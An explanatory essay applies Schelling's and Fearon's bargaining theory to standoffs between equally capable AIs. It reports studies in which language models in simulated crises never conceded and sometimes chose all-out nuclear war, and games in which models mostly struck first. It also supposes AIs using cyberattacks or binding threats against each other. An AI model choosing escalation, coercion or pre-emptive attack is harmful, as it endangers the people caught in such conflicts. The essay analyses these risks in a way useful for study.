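If two sides can neither agree nor profit from attacking, they may simply wait, as equal Stratego programs often do. Schelling explained how one side can still put pressure on the other. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. In a similar story on History News Network, the solution is to dance closer and closer to the edge. A climber only has to show that they will accept more risk of an accident than the other will. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

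Suppose the winner of the standoff gets 100, a side that gives in gets nothing, and each loses 1,000 if they fall. A climber who carries out a threat to jump loses 1,000 for certain. One who carries out a threat to take a 2% risk of falling loses only 20 on average, which may be worthwhile for a chance at 100.

If the dance can go on round after round, then in the equilibrium where both climbers behave alike, each has a one-in-six chance of giving in per round. Holding out then gains 100 one time in six and loses an average of 20 the other five times, so the gains and losses cancel. One climber wins in about 87% of these standoffs, both give in at once in 9%, and both fall in 4%. Halving the risk in each round barely changes the chance of a fall, because the climbers then hold out for longer.

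If neither AI ever gives in, a fall becomes more likely than not within 35 rounds. Like the gambler's ruin, such a standoff is certain to end eventually, but here both sides can lose everything at once. AIs that moved every minute instead of every day would finish 35 rounds in about half an hour. An AI that could bind itself might skip the rounds and commit to jumping unless the other gave in, but the outcome would be worse if both did this.

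In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested language models in simulated nuclear crises. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its choice of a severe but lesser nuclear option.

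The models could have made concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never did. Every game had a winner, including the three in which a model played a copy of itself. The rules left little room for a stalemate, because the side ahead at the end won if there was no knockout. Claude Sonnet 4's game against itself lasted seven turns, and GPT-5.2's lasted 40, the maximum. This is limited evidence about equal AIs, because each model played itself only once and the two countries had different strengths.

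### The advantage of striking first

The strongest reason to doubt that equal AIs would settle is that whichever attacks first may have better odds. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and because a victim can't retaliate later, the prospect of meeting again doesn't deter an attack.

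In the example with a prize of 100 and costs of 10, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 55% of the time. Each side then expects 45 from a surprise attack, so the range of stable deals narrows to those that give each side at least 45. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, only an even split is stable. At 65%, each side expects 55 from attacking, so every split gives at least one side a reason to attack. Peace would still be better for both than a war they start at the same moment, but neither can rely on the other to keep it.

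*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack. Fearon reports that the political scientist Robert Powell rejected this possibility for rational opponents. Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often makes war inevitable, because European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first but had lived in peace with the same weapons. The advantage does narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes it easier for other problems, such as bluffing, to prevent a deal. For AIs, the advantage could be large if a cyberattack could disable the other side's ability to respond, and small if each side had secure backups.

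Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave language models roughly the gunslingers' preferences. In each round, each model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. With two players and an unknown number of rounds, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. The share fell to 42.5% when the models could send each other nonbinding messages. With three players, 81% of games ended in an attack.

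When the two players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. A player has nothing to lose by attacking in the last round, so the other has a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models' instructions stated that a one-sided attack was the best outcome, and the models had nothing to divide, so the experiment measures how they respond to a temptation to strike first, not how often they would create one themselves. It suggests that equally capable AIs cannot rely on restraint alone when attacking is advantageous and no one can enforce a deal.
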